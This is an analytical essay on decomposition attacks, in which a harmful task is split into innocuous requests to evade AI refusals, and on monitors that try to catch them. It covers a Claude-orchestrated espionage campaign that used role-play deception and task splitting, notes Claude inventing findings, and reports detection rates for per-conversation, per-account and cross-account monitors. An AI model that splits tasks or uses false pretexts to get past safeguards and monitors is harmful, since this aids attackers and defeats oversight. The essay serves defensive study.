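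Suppose instead that the attacker finds out after each attempt whether a choice was right, and that each attempt is independent. He would finish after about 33 attempts without help and 22 with it. The same 15-point gain would save him a third of the attempts, which might matter a lot if each takes a month in a laboratory but very little if each takes a minute on a computer.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate what a model contributes. They don't measure the target model's ability to explain why something went wrong or suggest what to check next, as it can when answering open questions. They also don't measure the work an agent can do itself.

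Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups of novices the same harmless project, which the target model refuses to help with as a whole. Both groups would have web search and the best open model, but only one could also ask the target model for help with pieces of the project. The difference between the groups in how many finished, and how quickly, would measure the uplift from decomposition.

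According to Brown and colleagues, AI developers sometimes study how much a model helps people. But in the usual dangerous-capability tests, the user either has a version without safeguards or already has a jailbreak. Such tests may show how much the model could help when safeguards don't limit it, but not how much of that help someone could get by asking harmless-looking questions.

### What investigators have seen

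Real cases can show that people misuse models, but it is harder to tell from them whether an attacker split a task to avoid refusals, or whether he needed the model. In January 2025, a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel in Las Vegas, which left one person dead and seven injured. Brown and colleagues present the attack as an example of decomposition, quoting news reports that the bomber had asked ChatGPT about subjects such as ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

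These quotations show that he used ChatGPT while preparing, but not that he was refused help with the whole plan or kept his questions small to avoid a refusal. People usually look up one thing at a time anyway. He could also have found the law on fireworks with a web search, so it's unclear whether he gained anything beyond convenience.

The same problem affects their other example, in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Brown and colleagues write that the applicants split the fraud into harmless requests, such as cover letters and interview answers, and gained uplift by combining the results. But any job application consists of those steps, and an honest applicant would ask for the same help. Many open models can write a cover letter, and the example includes no estimate of how well the applicants would have done with one of those models.

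The evidence of splitting is much stronger in the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents doing the work didn't have the context showing that it was part of an attack.

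The system differed from the attacks in the experiments because Claude itself divided the work among other copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Such false stories are a common jailbreak technique, so the campaign combined deception with splitting. Nobody has reported trying the same tasks with deception alone or splitting alone, so it is unclear how much the splitting helped.

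Splitting a task isn't good evidence that someone is trying to avoid refusals, since developers routinely divide large jobs so that several agents can work at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another group, probably based in Changsha, China, whose lead agent divided reconnaissance among many agents running in parallel. The group might have organised the work the same way even if Claude had never refused anything.

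There is also no comparison with what the 2025 group could have done without Claude. The group was well funded and relied mostly on standard open-source tools. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. That shows how little human attention the work needed, but not how long the same people would have taken by themselves. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

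The most plausible gain is saved labour. In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm with AI compared with no AI, and considers speed, scale and depth. It found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, but concluded that AI has changed the economics of attacks. In one case, a French-speaking activist working alone pursued 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them. Anthropic judges that campaigns like this used to need teams. This is believable, but Anthropic didn't measure it, and it chose the cases because they were unusual.

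This definition also uses a more generous baseline than the experiments do. If the activist could have done the same with an open model, his uplift would be large compared with having no AI but zero compared with using the best alternative.

Attackers' behaviour is some evidence of what they expect to gain. Anthropic reports that several groups stole customers' access keys and used them to run their attacks on Claude. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. These groups could have downloaded an open model instead, so they presumably thought Claude offered something better. But a stolen key also provides free computing power, makes the activity look like the customer's, and can be sold. Any of these might be reason enough to steal one.

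## What a defender can do by looking at several requests together

The restaurant might have caught the customer if someone had read his questions together. Its chances depend on whether it can compare questions within one chat, across all of one customer's chats, or across all customers.

### One conversation

A monitor that reads a whole conversation works well if the attacker keeps all the subtasks in it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult hacking exercises. The monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, read one agent's conversation at a time and judged whether the agent was working on a hacking task or on ordinary software. When all the subtasks were in one conversation, it caught nearly every attack while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless sessions. It caught only about 20% of attacks when the attacker spread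 the subtasks over several accounts.

The attacks across several accounts could also carry out almost the whole break-in before the monitor noticed them, while it typically caught the single-conversation attacks when they were still gaining access. Even with the work spread out, the open model gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the exercises alone, solved 37% to 40% of them by directing GPT-5.2 agents that didn't know the full task. GPT-5.2 apparently also attempted the whole exercises when asked directly, so the attacks had to get past the monitor rather than a refusal.

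In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors proposed a lightweight "sequential monitor" that follows a user's requests through a session and adds up the signs of a harmful aim. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, object that it needs a stable user identity, because an attacker can reset the monitor's memory by starting again under another name. They also point out that the monitor's dataset, DecomposedHarm, covers 4,641 underlying tasks but contains no unrelated requests. A monitor tested only on that data never has to distinguish the fragments of an attack from ordinary questions.

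Liao and colleagues used data from the same project to test whether a guard can recognise a task from its pieces. They took 334 tasks, half of them harmful, with about six requests each. In one condition, they gave the guard a request together with up to five others from the same task, as if the traffic had already been sorted perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the guard, flagged 77.5% of the requests from harmful tasks, and about 95% of its flags were correct. It missed the rest despite having most of the task in its input, so a defender must both group the requests correctly and have a guard that can infer the task from them.

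### One account

An attacker can open a new chat for every question, so in 2025 Brown and colleagues built a monitor that follows each user across chats. They simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. A version of Llama Guard scored every request, and the monitor kept each user's 30 most suspicious ones. A second model then read those 30 together and labelled the user harmful or benign. A monitor that kept only the latest requests would be simpler, but it would soon lose a busy user's early ones.

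With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With Llama Guard, which is smaller and specially trained, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A longer record apparently helps mainly if the model reading it is good at finding patterns. The monitor needs only one extra model call and a short list for each user.

But most of its flags were wrong. The table shows the share of wrong flags when the monitor was strict enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The paper again calls these shares false positive rates, though they equal one minus the precision.

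| Share of requests that are harmful | Wrong flags, single prompts | Wrong flags, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86.1% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 100.0% | 82.6% |

Brown and colleagues say the account monitor "dramatically outperforms" the single-prompt one. Some of that advantage arises because the account monitor counts users, while the single-prompt monitor counts prompts. The single-prompt monitor has to find one harmful prompt among thousands, so its precision almost inevitably falls as harmful prompts become rarer, even if the share of users who are attackers stays the same.

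The last row is especially doubtful. If one request in 4,000 is harmful and nobody sends more than 400, at least 90% of the simulated attackers would have sent no harmful request. A monitor could catch 90% of them only by flagging many people without evidence. If the table comes from the simulation described in the paper, its steady precision may just reflect the share of simulated users who were attackers. The AUC of 0.86 is better evidence that the account record helps, though it probably comes from easier conditions.

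### Many accounts

If the attacker uses several accounts, the service has to find related requests among all users' traffic. In Liao and colleagues' method, the service keeps a bank of past requests. When a new one arrives, a small model retrieves the five that seem most likely to serve the same purpose. A guard then reads all six and decides whether they belong to a harmful task.

Related requests are hard to find because they may have little in common besides their purpose. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone building a robot, who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Starting from the battery question, an ordinary search tool would look for more questions about batteries. The researchers therefore trained their retrieval model on sets of requests from the same task.

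They tested it on 2,005 reworded requests, of which 1,102 came from harmful tasks and 903 from harmless ones.

| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 843 (76.5%) | 81 (9.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 817 (74.1%) | 78 (8.6%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 793 (72.0%) | 130 (14.4%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 645 (58.5%) | 32 (3.5%) |

Llama-3.1-8B caught 49.5% of harmful requests when retrieval supplied one related request, and 76.5% when it supplied five. The latter nearly matched the 77.5% it caught when the researchers supplied the right requests themselves.

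However, more than half of the requests in this test were harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Llama-3.1-8B would raise about 117 false alarms for each correct one. The test also put all the other fragments of a task in the bank before the guard judged a request. In a real attack, the first fragment has no earlier ones to retrieve, and by the time the guard has enough evidence, the attacker may already have most of the answers. But the defender may need to stop only one necessary fragment.

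Liao and colleagues also hid the fragments among 50,000 real user requests. The top search result still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five similar-looking fragments from other tasks for each search. In the hardest version of the test, the search tools found a match for only 51% to 62% of the fragments from harmful tasks. Innocent requests that resembled the attack were therefore a bigger problem than the amount of traffic.

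TwinGate, built by Sun and Li's team, also links requests by content and uses no account information. One of its two models learns to place fragments of the same harmful aim close together. The other, which gets no such training, keeps harmless requests on a similar topic from being treated as suspicious too. On the team's own data, TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful aims and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

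The 2026 monitoring system by Brown and colleagues runs its most compute-intensive check in only a few cases. A lightweight monitor scores every request, and the system puts each one in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts. A language model reads requests from a cluster together only if the new request looks suspicious enough or the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious ones.

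This monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The tests used 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, and its lead over the standard monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew. Attacks would presumably make up a much smaller share of traffic on a large service. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt from several accounts.

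### When accounts can't be linked

Suppose three accounts ask the restaurant questions on the same day, one about smoky ingredients, one about vinegar and one about burning sugar. They may belong to one customer who will combine the answers, or to three people cooking different dinners. If the accounts show no sign of a connection, the restaurant has the same record in both cases, so any rule it applies to that record must treat both cases alike.

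Sun and colleagues prove this in general for monitors that have the full history of requests and all the account information the service can observe. Their argument about single requests therefore also applies to a complete record of everyone's requests, no matter how capable the model reading it is.

A monitor can still be useful when account history helps it tell honest users from attackers. Suppose the honest questions about vinegar come mostly from a cookery school that has used the same account for years. The restaurant can answer the school and refuse strangers. But if honest cooks also use new accounts, it has to refuse them along with the attacker.

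The cost of refusing them follows from a simple formula. Suppose the recipe needs all three answers, and in a given week 20 honest cooks ask about smoke, 10 about vinegar and 50 about sugar. The cheapest way to stop the attack is to refuse every question about vinegar, which turns away 10 honest cooks. Call this number D. If the restaurant is willing to turn away only B honest cooks on average, the lowest success rate it can force on the attacker is

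1 − B / D.

With B = 2, the defender can refuse the vinegar question one time in five, so the attack still succeeds 80% of the time. This assumes the attacker doesn't retry and nothing distinguishes his request from the honest ones.

Sun and colleagues applied this to their 91 programming tasks and 11,393 matched harmless requests, each asking for the same piece of code as an attack fragment. Across all the tasks, D is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of the matched requests. If the service may refuse only 1% of them, B is about 114, and even an ideal defender that protected all tasks equally could only reduce the attacker's success to about 94%. When the honest requests came from stable, recognisable groups, the ideal defender could stop every attack by refusing 0.8% of them.

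### How real monitors did

The researchers also tested ten policies, including no defence. To count as usable, a policy had to meet the same limits as the single-request guards, 1% for matched harmless requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic. The table shows four of the policies on the main test tasks, with an attacker who tried each request once. An attack counts as successful if the attacker received every piece he needed.

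| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Running summary of requests, after Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts, after Brown and colleagues (2026) | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of which piece each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% |

The best policy that stayed within both limits, the running summary, stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. The policy with exact knowledge stopped them all but refused more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. On 11 task families not used to develop the defences, attacks got past every usable policy at least 99% of the time, and always succeeded when the attacker could try a second time. More generally, an attacker who can learn from what a monitor blocks has a large advantage over one who can't.

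The better results for TwinGate and the cluster monitor came from tests with different harmless traffic. In the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, this was mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so a monitor could do well by recognising that a group of requests was about hacking. Five of the eight scoring methods in the later test could also recognise the subject, with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher, but that didn't help separate attackers from honest users, who were asking for the same things. Another difference is that the adapted cluster monitor received only the requests, whereas the original could read what the agents did.

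How discouraging the test is therefore depends on how many honest users request the same pieces from accounts that look new, and nobody knows that number for real services. When Sun and colleagues kept only one matched request for each attack request, the running summary reduced first-try success to about 40%, though success rose to 84% with five tries. A monitor might therefore help somewhat against attacks that need rare, specialised answers, even if it can't link the accounts.

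### Adding the missing information

Sun and colleagues suggest that a service can still look for evidence of who is behind the accounts, or limit what people can do with the answers.

Verifying identity addresses the problem most directly. If the restaurant knows that one person owns all three accounts, it can consider their questions together. Payment records and an account's reputation give weaker evidence of identity. In their 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could adopt the identity checks that banks must carry out. They add that switching between accounts takes effort and may look unusual. Anthropic found and banned accounts in the espionage campaign, so investigators can sometimes link the pieces of an attack.

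A fee or a delay for each new account would also help, because an attacker needs many accounts and most honest users need only one. If a verified account cost 20 euros, someone who used a separate account for each of seven questions would pay 140 euros. That would deter someone who wants a sauce recipe, but not a state-backed group. Honest users would also have to pay 20 euros each or go elsewhere.

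Identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents and discourage those with a good reason to stay anonymous. Searching across sessions also requires storing sensitive histories. Liao and colleagues warn that a system could combine an innocent person's unrelated questions into something that looks harmful. Privacy-preserving credentials might help by letting people prove they meet a requirement without revealing who they are. But even a complete record at one company doesn't include what the same person asked another company's model.

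A provider can instead control how people use the output. For example, it could run an agent's code in a closed environment, or allow security tests only on systems the user has permission to test. The provider could then see what the pieces do together, or keep them from working outside the approved setting. Honest security researchers would have to apply for access and might have to wait. These controls suit agents better than chat assistants, because a provider can't control what someone does with a written answer after sending it.
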